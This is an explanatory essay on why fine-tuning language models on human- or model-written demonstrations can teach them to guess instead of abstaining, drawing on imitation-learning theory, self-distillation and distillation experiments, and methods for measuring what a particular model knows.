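# Why human-written examples cannot easily teach a language model to answer only what it knows

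## What does it mean for the right answer to depend on what the model knows?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People often ask such models factual questions. When a model lacks the relevant fact, it can still produce a fluent answer, whereas an encyclopaedia would have no entry. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. The model could instead abstain by saying "I don't know" or something similar. Whether it should answer or abstain depends partly on the question and partly on what the model knows.

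*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives an obscure question about which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. Suppose someone asks two models this question many times, and neither can search the web. Model A answers "Oasis" nine times in ten, while Model B does so once in ten and otherwise names some other band. A should answer, but B should abstain or at least hedge. The question and the true answer are the same for both models, but q(x), the probability that a given model's answer to question x is correct, is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The minimum q(x) that justifies answering depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, but A is above and B is below any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9.

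Real models often differ in which facts they know. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, asked five open-weight models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and in English, and sampled eight answers to each question. They counted a fact as known to a model if at least three quarters of its usable answers were right. For each pair of models, they then divided the number of facts both knew by the number at least one knew. Two models that know 100 facts each and have 50 in common would score 50/150, or 0.33. For models from different developers, this overlap ranged from 0.16 to 0.61. That is five to twelve times what chance would produce, so models tend to learn the same facts, but what one model knows is a poor guide to what another knows.

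When two models come from the same developer's family, the larger one is more likely to know what the smaller one knows. In Arabic, Google's Gemma-4 31B knew 12.9% of the facts and the smaller Gemma-4 12B knew 6.5%. Their overlap was 0.40, not far below the 0.50 it would have been if the larger model knew everything the smaller one did.

Models from different developers overlapped much more in what they didn't know than in what they knew, at 0.75 to 0.91 for the unknown facts. The researchers deliberately chose an obscure domain, and each model failed on between 67% and 93% of the facts. In such a domain, a person who wrote "I don't know" for every question would be right on most of them, whichever of the five models was being trained. That answer would be wrong for the minority of facts that the particular model had learned, which differ from model to model.

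### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting base model contains a lot of information but is awkward to use. Goldberg (2023) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a base model given a question may answer it, but may just as well produce more questions or a remark about why the question matters, since all of these follow questions in ordinary writing.

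Most of what a model can recall comes from this stage. This is usually called parametric knowledge, which *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) defines as knowledge held in the weights from training, in contrast to text that a system fetches when someone asks. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many places, but they are less reliable on facts that appear only once. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the pre-training text occur there exactly once, we should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that luck also matters, and that what a model retains from a few mentions varies between training runs.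 This is a conjecture, because they observed only the models' answers and not the training text, but it would explain why the known sets differ.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to respond to requests. People write demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with a target response, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce the target word for word. For example, the prompt might be the Boardwalk question and the target "Oasis". Training on this demonstration raises the probability of "Oasis" after that prompt and lowers the probability of every other response, including "I don't know". SFT is a form of what researchers in robotics and game-playing call behaviour cloning.

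In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own response rather than copying a supplied text, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A simple reward function for the Boardwalk question would give 1 point for "Oasis", 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for any other band. Where no exact rule exists, developers often train a second model, a reward model, to predict the score. RL is harder to run than SFT. Goldberg points out that the score usually arrives only at the end of a response, so the training method has to determine which parts contributed to it.

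RL of this kind is on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the current version of the model being trained, not from a much earlier version or a different model. SFT gives models A and B the same target, but in on-policy RL with the reward function above, A's attempts would mostly earn 1 and B's would mostly earn −1. The training signal therefore differs between them even if nobody has examined what either one knows.

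### How firm is "knows"?

A model's knowledge of a fact is a matter of degree, though it is convenient to say that the model either knows the fact or doesn't. Calderon and colleagues treat factual knowledge as the ability to answer short questions correctly without outside tools. They sample eight responses to each question, discard any that a grader can't mark right or wrong, and calculate the share of the rest that is correct. This share amounts to an estimate of q(x).

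Their results also show that q(x) depends on how the question is worded and how the model is run. A model may correctly state where Oasis played its first gig and still fail when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, on 2,150 facts drawn from Wikipedia. The models could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the passage leading up to each one, but they failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Letting them reason recovered a good part of the loss. What the model knows therefore depends somewhat on the conditions of use, and so does whether it should abstain. Someone writing training examples would have to anticipate both the model and the conditions in which it will be used.

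### Calibration

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some usable indication of how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example from statistics, a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on.

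Calibration is different from knowledge. Suppose a model answers nine of ten questions correctly but gives each answer a confidence of 50%. It is accurate but badly calibrated, and a user who relied on its stated confidence would discard many correct answers. A second model that gets one of the ten right and gives every answer a confidence of 10% is perfectly calibrated, even though it knows very little.

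Good calibration is not quite enough for abstention either, because confidence also has to vary from question to question with q(x). Suppose two models each get five of the ten questions right. One assigns 50% confidence to all ten answers, while the other assigns 100% to its five correct answers and 0% to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first model's confidence doesn't distinguish the five questions it should decline from the five it should answer.

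The confidence doesn't have to appear as a number, either. Kalai and colleagues propose a test of what they call behavioural calibration. The tester instructs the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, repeats this with other thresholds, and checks from its accuracy and error rates whether it answers and abstains accordingly. Further training can also worsen calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 shows this in an example that Kalai and colleagues reprint, where the base model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning.

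### Abstention

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum. At one end is a plain "I don't know", and further along are partial forms, in which the model expresses doubt but still gives a tentative answer. A model can also hedge by being less specific. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. His birthday is in autumn, so "sometime in autumn" would have been correct, and the model might have known that much.

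Wen and colleagues distinguish three reasons for a model to abstain: the query is flawed, for instance because it is ambiguous or asks for something nobody could know; answering would conflict with human values, such as safety or privacy; or this particular model is too likely to be wrong. Only the third depends on what the model knows. A person writing demonstrations can recognise an unanswerable or dangerous question by reading it, but cannot tell from the wording of the Boardwalk question whether the model in training has a q(x) of 0.9 or 0.1.

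Models that know about the same amount can differ in how readily they abstain. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to describe people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable descriptions 38.80% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of the questions and Gemma on 58.67%. By subtraction, Llama declined to answer about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%.

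The same split appears among the strongest current models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of factual questions across professional and academic fields. Models answer without search tools, and a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention. Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind the benchmark, now publishes results for an updated version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It uses "hallucination rate" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

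According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly at the high setting. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, was 11%, so it gave wrong answers to fewer than 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had hallucination rates of 50%. Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, answered ten percentage points fewer questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of only 4%, so the newer model recalled more but was less reliable at declining to answer when it didn't know.

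How often a single model abstains can even vary for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. Aijaz and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B about facts it did not know, and it hedged on 51.5% when the questions were in Arabic and 5.0% when they were in English.

### Three kinds of request

The right answer to most requests does not depend in this way on which facts the model knows. Goldberg sorts requests into three kinds. In text-grounded requests, the user supplies a document and asks for a summary, a translation or a figure from it. The second kind is knowledge-seeking, such as a question about the common causes of flu, which the model has to answer from its own parametric knowledge. The third kind is creative, such as a request for a story.

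For a text-grounded request, the person who writes the demonstration and the model that learns from it have the same evidence. If the document gives the population of Israel, the right response for both model A and model B is that number. If it doesn't, the right response for both is to say that the document doesn't give it. A request for a story has no true answer that a model could fail to know. Only a knowledge-seeking request relies on knowledge that the model may or may not have, and the writer cannot see whether the model has it.

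These types of request overlap a little. Writing a biography is a composition task, but it relies on facts, any of which the model may not know. A model can also fail on a question about supplied text because it lacks skill. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the evidence was in the question. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and got it right. Here too the best response differs between models, but the cause is ability, and better training on the task can remove the difference. A search tool turns many knowledge-seeking requests into text-grounded ones, but the original problem remains whenever the search returns nothing useful.

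For knowledge-seeking requests, the desired response is a function f(x, m) of the question x and the model m. The model should answer if its q(x) is above the chosen cut-off and otherwise abstain. A human-written demonstration is instead a function g(x, a) of the question and its author a, because its content depends on what the author remembers, looks up or admits to not knowing. The same problem arises when the author is another model, as developers often train one model on the output of another. Goldberg notes that the two models probably know different sets of facts, so the demonstration still doesn't depend on what m knows.

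The target "Oasis" suits model A, but it trains model B to give an answer that B could only have guessed. The target "I don't know" suits B, but it trains A to withhold an answer that A would have got right nine times in ten.

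## Why does copying correct human answers teach a model to guess?

"Oasis" is the true answer to the Boardwalk question, but training model B to give it may make B's answers to other questions worse. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) credits this argument to three people. Leo Gao published a version in 2021. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, presented another in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, and Goldberg's essay from the same month largely restates that talk at greater length.

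According to Goldberg, the effect of training on a demonstration with a correct answer depends on whether the model has already learned the fact. If it has, training strengthens the link between question and answer, and the model will probably handle similar questions in the same way. If it hasn't, training still pushes it towards the answer. The model may simply memorise this question and answer, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful, since developers want good behaviour on questions outside the training set. Or it may learn to produce a plausible answer whether or not it has learned the fact, in which case generalisation, normally the aim of training, makes the result worse. The people who write the demonstrations can't avoid such questions, because they can't tell which facts the model has learned.

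### Schulman's picture of fine-tuning

The news site The Decoder reported that Schulman, in his talk, compared the facts in a pre-trained model to a knowledge graph, a web of linked facts. He described fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on this graph and puts the result into words. Suppose a demonstration asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the target "Sci-Fi". The model almost certainly has this fact from pre-training, so the demonstration only teaches it to look up a fact it already has and state it.

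Another demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the target "Solo", but this time the pre-training text contained nothing about the film. A function that only reads stored facts could not produce the target, but one that makes up a likely title might well do so, because the title is easy to guess from the character's name. Training favours whatever makes the target more probable, which here is guessing. Schulman added that unsuitable targets can instead teach a model to withhold information.

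He still thought the fine-tuning data should include responses that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, because a model can learn from them how to do these things. It can't learn from them when to do so, and he proposed using RL to teach that. This approach depends on the claim that models can estimate whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions.

### Who knows what

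The share of unsuitable examples in a training set depends on how much the writer's knowledge overlaps with the model's. Suppose the writer knows 60% of the facts, answers those correctly, and writes "I don't know" for the rest. Suppose also that the model knows 50% of the facts, and is equally likely to know a fact whether or not the writer knows it.

| | Model knows the fact (50%) | Model doesn't know it (50%) |
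|---|---|---|
| Writer knows it and gives the answer (60%) | 30%: trains the model to state what it knows | 30%: trains the model to guess |
| Writer doesn't know it and writes "I don't know" (40%) | 20%: trains the model to withhold what it knows | 20%: trains the model to abstain when it should |

Only half of the demonstrations suit this model. Because the model knows exactly half the facts, that share stays at 50% however much the writer knows. If the writer looks up every answer, the "I don't know" targets disappear and the share that trains guessing rises from 30% to 50%, so the research only replaces needless abstentions with guesses.

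Assuming that the writer's knowledge is independent of the model's is pessimistic, because people and models both tend to know famous facts and miss obscure ones. If the writer knew everything the model knew plus another 10% of the facts, 90% of the demonstrations would match the model's knowledge, 10% would train it to guess, and none would train it to withhold answers it knows.

### The averaging formula

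Gao's argument describes what a model learns from targets that depend on information it lacks. Let x be the question, a the response, and h the information that the writer has and the model doesn't, in this case the name of the band. The writer chooses a on the basis of both x and h. The model has only x, so the best it can do is to match the writer's behaviour on average:

P(a | x) = Σ_h P(a | x, h) P(h | x)

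Here P(a | x, h) is the probability that the writer would give response a if h were true, and P(h | x) is the probability of h given the question alone. The sum runs over every possible h. Gao pointed out that sampling a response from this average is equivalent to drawing one h at random from P(h | x) and then responding as someone who had observed that h would.

Suppose model B gives Oasis a probability of 10% and each of three other bands 30%. A writer who knows the band names it, so P(a | x, h) is 1 for that band and 0 for any other response. Under the formula, B then names Oasis 10% of the time and each of the other bands 30% of the time. B never says "I don't know", because a writer who knew the answer would never say it. Someone who asked many times and compared the answers would see B's uncertainty, but a user who asks once gets a single band, worded as if by a person who knows.

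The same reasoning applies to a writer who sometimes abstains. In the table, 40% of the targets are "I don't know", and neither the wording of the question nor the model's own knowledge helps predict which. An ideal imitator would therefore abstain on 40% of questions, whether or not it knew the answer. This would match the writer's rate, but the right rate for the model was 50%. Half of the answers it gave would be guesses.

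Gao was particularly worried that the model gives no sign of this failure. In principle, a developer could put everything the writer knows into the prompt, so that no h remained. In practice, people rely on far more background than they notice, and if the developer leaves something out, the model guesses it.

### Imitating a better-informed expert

Researchers in robotics and game-playing had already met this problem, because they often train a "student" program to copy a "teacher" that has a map or other information the student lacks. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of the averaging result in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. For any observation, a student that imitates perfectly takes each action as often as the teacher does on average across all the situations that produce that observation.

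Their example of the damage has N doors. The first gives a reward of 1 and opens with a code, which the student can learn by trial and error. The others need no code. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the rest give −2, and the good door changes from one episode to the next. A teacher who knows where the good door is always opens it. The student sees the teacher open each of the uncoded doors about equally often and learns to pick one of them at random, for an average reward of −2(N−3)/(N−1). With four doors that is about −0.67, although the student could have reliably earned 1 from the first door. The coded door corresponds to "I don't know". It is the best choice for anyone who doesn't know where the good door is, but the teacher never needs it and so never demonstrates it. In a related navigation task, students learned better from teachers whose field of view was closer to their own.

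*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) derives the same sampling rule as Gao and identifies a further problem that arises after the model guesses. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and a model learns from an expert who always knows which is which. Acting alone, the model picks a box at random. But in all its data, whoever opened box 1 did so because the prize was there. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, it becomes certain that the box it picked holds the prize. The paper calls this self-delusion. The model should instead infer nothing about where the prize is from a choice it made without that information.

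In the Boardwalk question, once B has written "Oasis" or some other name, it may continue as if a knowledgeable person had written that name, and add a date and a set list. Schulman also listed continuing from an earlier mistake as one source of hallucination. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text reveals most of what the expert knew, and large when the text is ambiguous and the model has no way to find out more.

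Some learners can recover from a bad first guess. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, simulated a choice among five levers, where the expert knew the right one and the learner got only noisy feedback after each pull. In some settings, the behaviour-cloned learner picked a lever at random and was still repeating that choice after 2,000 pulls, so it was right in one run out of five. Learners trained on-policy, on the consequences of their own choices, matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) similarly argues that a learner with access to the history can infer some of what the expert saw.

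That kind of recovery helps only to a limited extent with factual questions, because a model usually gets no feedback before it has to answer. In the prize-or-frog example, the first choice is still a coin toss after the delusion is removed, because the expert never declined to choose and so the imitator doesn't learn to decline. To change the first choice, training has to make abstaining worth more than a bad guess. Imitating an expert who always knows the answer cannot do this, whether or not the training is on-policy.

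A learner can still sometimes learn from a better-informed expert. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact criterion for when this is feasible, based on a diagram of what causes what. It can fail when the learner doesn't observe something that influences the expert's choice.

### Tests with language models

Self-distillation allows a fairly clean test because the same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes the solution to a problem and the student's doesn't, so at the start of training they differ only in their prompts.

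*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves the averaging result for this setting and calculates how much error remains after perfect training. The remaining error equals the information that the teacher's next word carries about the part of the prompt the student can't see. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If we treat the band's name as a single word, the error on the Boardwalk question is about 1.9 bits for model B, with the percentages above, and about 0.5 bits for model A, with 90% on Oasis and 10% on one other band. The student can't reduce these figures by imitating the teacher better, only by getting the missing information.

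They then measured the teacher's advantage on mathematics problems by cutting off the student's attempts partway through and letting the model finish them with or without the reference solution. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the right one 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had ended correctly, it did so 99% of the time with the solution and 95% without it. The teacher's extra information mattered mostly where the student was failing, and about 70% of the updates in standard self-distillation came from those failed attempts. Copying worked better where the student could nearly have produced the response itself. When Hossain and colleagues trained only on attempts that reached the right answer, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.05 points higher on average than with the standard method.

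Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, examined how an informed teacher's responses affect the expression of doubt. They took 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in one to four of eight attempts. Without help, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" an average of 182.5 times per response. With the full solution in its prompt, it used them 8.8 times.

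The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses, either all written unaided or all written with the solution in view. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses, and to 20.2% after training on the informed ones. The informed responses were also much shorter, about 2,000 tokens (word pieces) against 12,000, so the model may have scored lower partly because it learned to reason less, and not only because it learned to sound sure.

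The AIME score still fell by about 40% when the student wrote its own attempts and the informed teacher corrected them word by word, whereas RL that rewarded correct final answers raised it slightly. But in chemistry, the informed teacher shortened responses and quickly improved scores. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to chemistry's narrower range of tasks, which leaves less need for doubt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, also concludes that the harm depends on what kind of information the teacher has.

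These experiments support the idea that correct demonstrations can teach a model the demonstrator's confidence without the knowledge that justified it. However, they measure mathematical accuracy, and abandoning doubts in the middle of a proof is not quite the same as inventing the name of a band.

### Copying another model's answers

Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's output is called distillation. Stanford's Alpaca, an early and much-copied example, used text from an OpenAI model. Schulman predicted that small models trained this way would hallucinate more, because they learn to answer like a system with more knowledge. Goldberg expected the small model to make up answers when only the larger model knew the facts, and to decline to answer when only the small model knew them.

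Aijaz and colleagues tested two Gemma models on Arabic Wikipedia, and their results show how large the mismatch could be. Suppose the larger model wrote demonstrations for the smaller one, answering exactly what it knew and abstaining otherwise. Based on the measured overlap, the smaller model would lack the fact in about 57% of the demonstrations that contained an answer. The target would also be "I don't know" for about 15% of the facts the smaller model did know. An ordinary pairing could easily be worse, because these two models come from the same developer and the teacher in this example abstains perfectly.

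Gudibande and colleagues tested imitation by fine-tuning versions of Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT's output. The models easily picked up ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 rated 57% of responses as authoritative in tone before the training and 98–99% after, about the same as for ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated around 70% of the best imitator's responses as good as ChatGPT's or better. But training on a broad mix of conversations reduced accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics in Wikipedia, from 17% to 10% for the model with 7 billion parameters and from 20% to 15% for the one with 13 billion.

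The drop is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. The researchers suggest that conversational training data may be a poor fit for a test with short answers, and they did not report how often the models guessed when they could have abstained. They also found that training on a better-informed model's answers can improve accuracy. When they trained the same models on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, accuracy rose to 22% and 27%, compared with ChatGPT's own 31%. This can be reconciled with Schulman's account, since many of these examples would have taught the models to state facts they had already learned. A test that counts only correct answers also rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention.

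The imitators produced less toxic text as their training data grew, which the researchers attributed to their learning to decline requests as ChatGPT does. Such refusals depend on how the request is worded rather than on what the model knows, so imitators can copy them more safely than they can copy "I don't know".

### Calculators and clarifying questions

Gao's argument applies to any action whose value depends on the ability of the person or model taking it. Suppose using a calculator takes a little effort. A person who is good at mental arithmetic will rarely use it, and a model that imitates this person will rarely use it either, even if it gets many of the sums wrong. If the model is better at arithmetic than the person, it will use the calculator too often. The person and the model both see the whole sum and differ only in what they can work out from it.

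The same problem affects clarifying questions. A demonstrator with plenty of common sense seldom has to ask what someone meant, so an imitator with less common sense asks too seldom and silently picks an interpretation. Gao thought the reverse error, asking for information the model doesn't need, was less dangerous but wasteful, and could make the model look less capable than it is. A single model could make both errors in different subjects. Gao expected the problem to persist in models more capable than people, because imitation trains them to match the demonstrator rather than to be calibrated about their own abilities.

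### How much of this is proved?

The averaging theorem is correct, but it concerns information that varies between situations the learner can't tell apart. In the doors example, the good door changes from episode to episode, so the learner can't memorise it. The answer to the Boardwalk question never changes, so a model that trains on it can memorise "Oasis" and then imitate the writer perfectly on that question.

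Several readers raised this objection in the comments under Goldberg's essay. One argued that Schulman's account holds only if fine-tuning leaves the stored facts alone, as it might when developers adjust just the last few layers. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, much as pre-training does, and so could teach the model the missing fact. Another said that a demonstration about that film should raise the probability of "Solo". A third cited OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which hallucinated more after RL than after demonstrations alone.

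Storing new facts solves the problem only for the questions in the training set. Gudibande and colleagues estimate that there is perhaps a thousandth as much imitation data as pre-training data, so nearly all the questions that users later ask will be absent from it. For those, a model has to rely on whatever it learned about that kind of question in general. A single demonstration could also both store a fact and teach some habit of guessing. Researchers can study how much of each occurs by fine-tuning models on facts the models are known to lack.

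Whether the model learns to guess should also depend on how closely the writer's ignorance matches its own. Suppose the model has some internal signal of whether it knows a fact. In the table, the targets contain an answer for 60% of the facts the model knows and 60% of those it doesn't, so using the signal would not help it predict the target. If the writer and model each knew as many facts as before, but the share of all facts that both knew rose from 30% to 40%, the targets would contain an answer for 80% of the facts the model knows and 40% of those it doesn't. Using the signal would then help the model fit the demonstrations. Ordinary demonstrations could therefore teach some appropriate abstention, as long as the writers answer from memory. If they look everything up, every target is an answer and the signal is useless again.

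Goldberg writes that his argument "provably holds", but the only part that follows from logic alone is that people who write correct answers without knowing what the model knows will sometimes include facts it lacks. Weihs and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues prove how an ideal imitator behaves when it can't obtain information that its teacher has. It remains a conjecture that real models fine-tuned on ordinary data learn to answer even when they don't know, and that they do so often enough to matter.

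Goldberg's conclusion that developers must use RL is also stronger than his premises support, since they show only that the training signal has to depend on what the particular model knows. Scoring the model's own answers is one way to do this, but a developer who could find out which facts the model knew could also write demonstrations to match.

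## How can anyone find out what a particular model knows?

A developer who wants demonstrations to match a model's knowledge has to measure that knowledge first. The model's weights have no index for looking up facts, so the evidence has to come from what the model writes or from the numbers it computes while processing a question. Researchers have several procedures for this, which differ in what they count as known.

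### Asking the same question many times

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts with a procedure called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They applied it to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and to EntityQuestions, a set of short questions generated from Wikidata.

A base model may not treat a bare question as something to answer, so each prompt began with four solved examples of the same kind. For instance, the model would see four other places and their locations before "Where is Paris located?" The researchers drew ten random sets of four examples for each question. With each set, they collected one greedy answer, for which the model always takes the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, for which it picks tokens partly by chance. They compared the resulting 170 answers per question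 with the answer in the dataset and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Rule | Example and correct answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda (the model sometimes put Belmopan) | 23% |
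| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist (greedy answers included film director and actor) | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County (answers included Louisiana and Texas) | 36% |

Greedy answers are not random, so a fact is MaybeKnown when the model's top answer depends on which four examples came before the question. Nearly a quarter of the questions were in this group. A developer who tested each fact with a single prompt would have misclassified many of them.

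The categories predict how often the model answers correctly after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the model on several sets of other questions and stopped each run when accuracy on held-out questions peaked. The resulting models answered 95–99% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, 53–70% of MaybeKnown ones, 6.5–14% of WeaklyKnown ones and under 2% of Unknown ones. However, the method required more than 15 million answers for the whole dataset, and it needs short answers that a program can mark. The researchers tried it on only one model.

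SliCK counts the first three categories as known, on the grounds that a model that ever gives the right answer must have some association with the fact. Model B from the Boardwalk example names Oasis about once in ten attempts, so it would almost certainly do so at least once in 170 and count as knowing the answer, even though it should abstain. Aijaz and colleagues required at least three quarters of answers to be correct, so B would not count as knowing it under their rule. SliCK's standard suits its original purpose of finding training examples that contain new facts, but a developer deciding whether the model should answer needs an estimate of q(x).

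### Asking the model about itself

An older approach asks the model to assess its own answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested it on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. After the model answered a question, they showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and recorded the probability it gave to (A), which they call P(True).

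With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. It improved when the prompt included 20 worked examples, and improved again on short-answer tasks when the prompt also included five of the model's own sampled answers for comparison. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. But the models did badly when "none of the above" replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice test. Even the largest chose it too rarely, which suggests they may also have trouble abstaining, since choosing "none of the above" also means declining every answer offered.

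P(True) applies only once there is an answer to evaluate. The same researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would get it right, a prediction they call P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", and the model learned to output a probability close to two thirds. Lucky guesses also count towards the "I know" labels. For example, if someone asks for any composite number up to 100, a random choice is right about three times in four.

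A common measure of such predictions is AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen question it can't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. After training on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a story. P(IK) also changed with the text in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

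P(IK) could achieve much of this by recognising hard questions, without containing anything specific to the model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of the same size and similar ability that had learned from different text, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's P(IK) averaged 46% on the questions only it could answer and 41% on those only the other could. The second model's averages were 48% and 41%. So P(IK) did reflect what each particular model knew, but only slightly. A predictor trained on one model's results also did almost as well when it was built from the other model. The AUROC was 0.86 either way in one case, and 0.85 instead of 0.87 in the other.

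This matters because a person can also judge how hard a question is. If a model could judge only that, its abstentions would be little better informed than a good human annotator's. But the questions on which two similar models disagree are probably borderline for both, so this was a demanding test.

P(True) has continued to work fairly well in later tests. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested it on three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For all three models and all four types of question, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probability of generating each answer did. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number worked poorly. An experiment in *Not One Belief* (2026) may help explain why. In several models, stated confidence predicted whether the model would later answer or abstain better than it predicted whether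 the answer was correct. Stated confidence may therefore be closer to a measure of the model's willingness to answer than to an estimate of q(x).

### Agreement between answers

All the tests described so far require someone to know the correct answer, either to mark the samples or to check that the scores are meaningful. Another approach measures only how much a model's answers agree with each other. Comparing the text alone would count "Oasis" and "It was Oasis" as different answers, even though they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

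*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting hallucinations, sets out the calculation. A tester samples K answers, and a second model judges whether each answer implies the other. Two answers go into the same group if the implication holds in both directions. The share of answers in group k is p_k, and the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

The entropy of the answers' meanings is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread across more meanings. For the Boardwalk question, it is 0.5 bits for model A and 1.9 bits for model B, the same as the imitation errors calculated earlier. A developer could therefore tell the two models apart without knowing who played at the club.

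The main weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, using five answers per question. Average entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, a difference too small to detect errors reliably, with an AUROC of only 0.58. A model that has learned a popular myth repeats it every time, so its entropy is low and its q(x) is close to zero.

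Sampling also takes a lot of computation. According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues proposed avoiding the extra computation by predicting semantic entropy from the model's internal activity in one pass.

### Reading the hidden states

For every token a model processes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from the hidden state, such as whether an answer is correct. On the misconception questions above, probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92.

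Probes often do much worse on data unlike their training data. In one extreme case from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on the early layers separated true from false statements almost perfectly, but their labels were nearly reversed when the statements contained "not". Probes on the middle layers did much better with negation.

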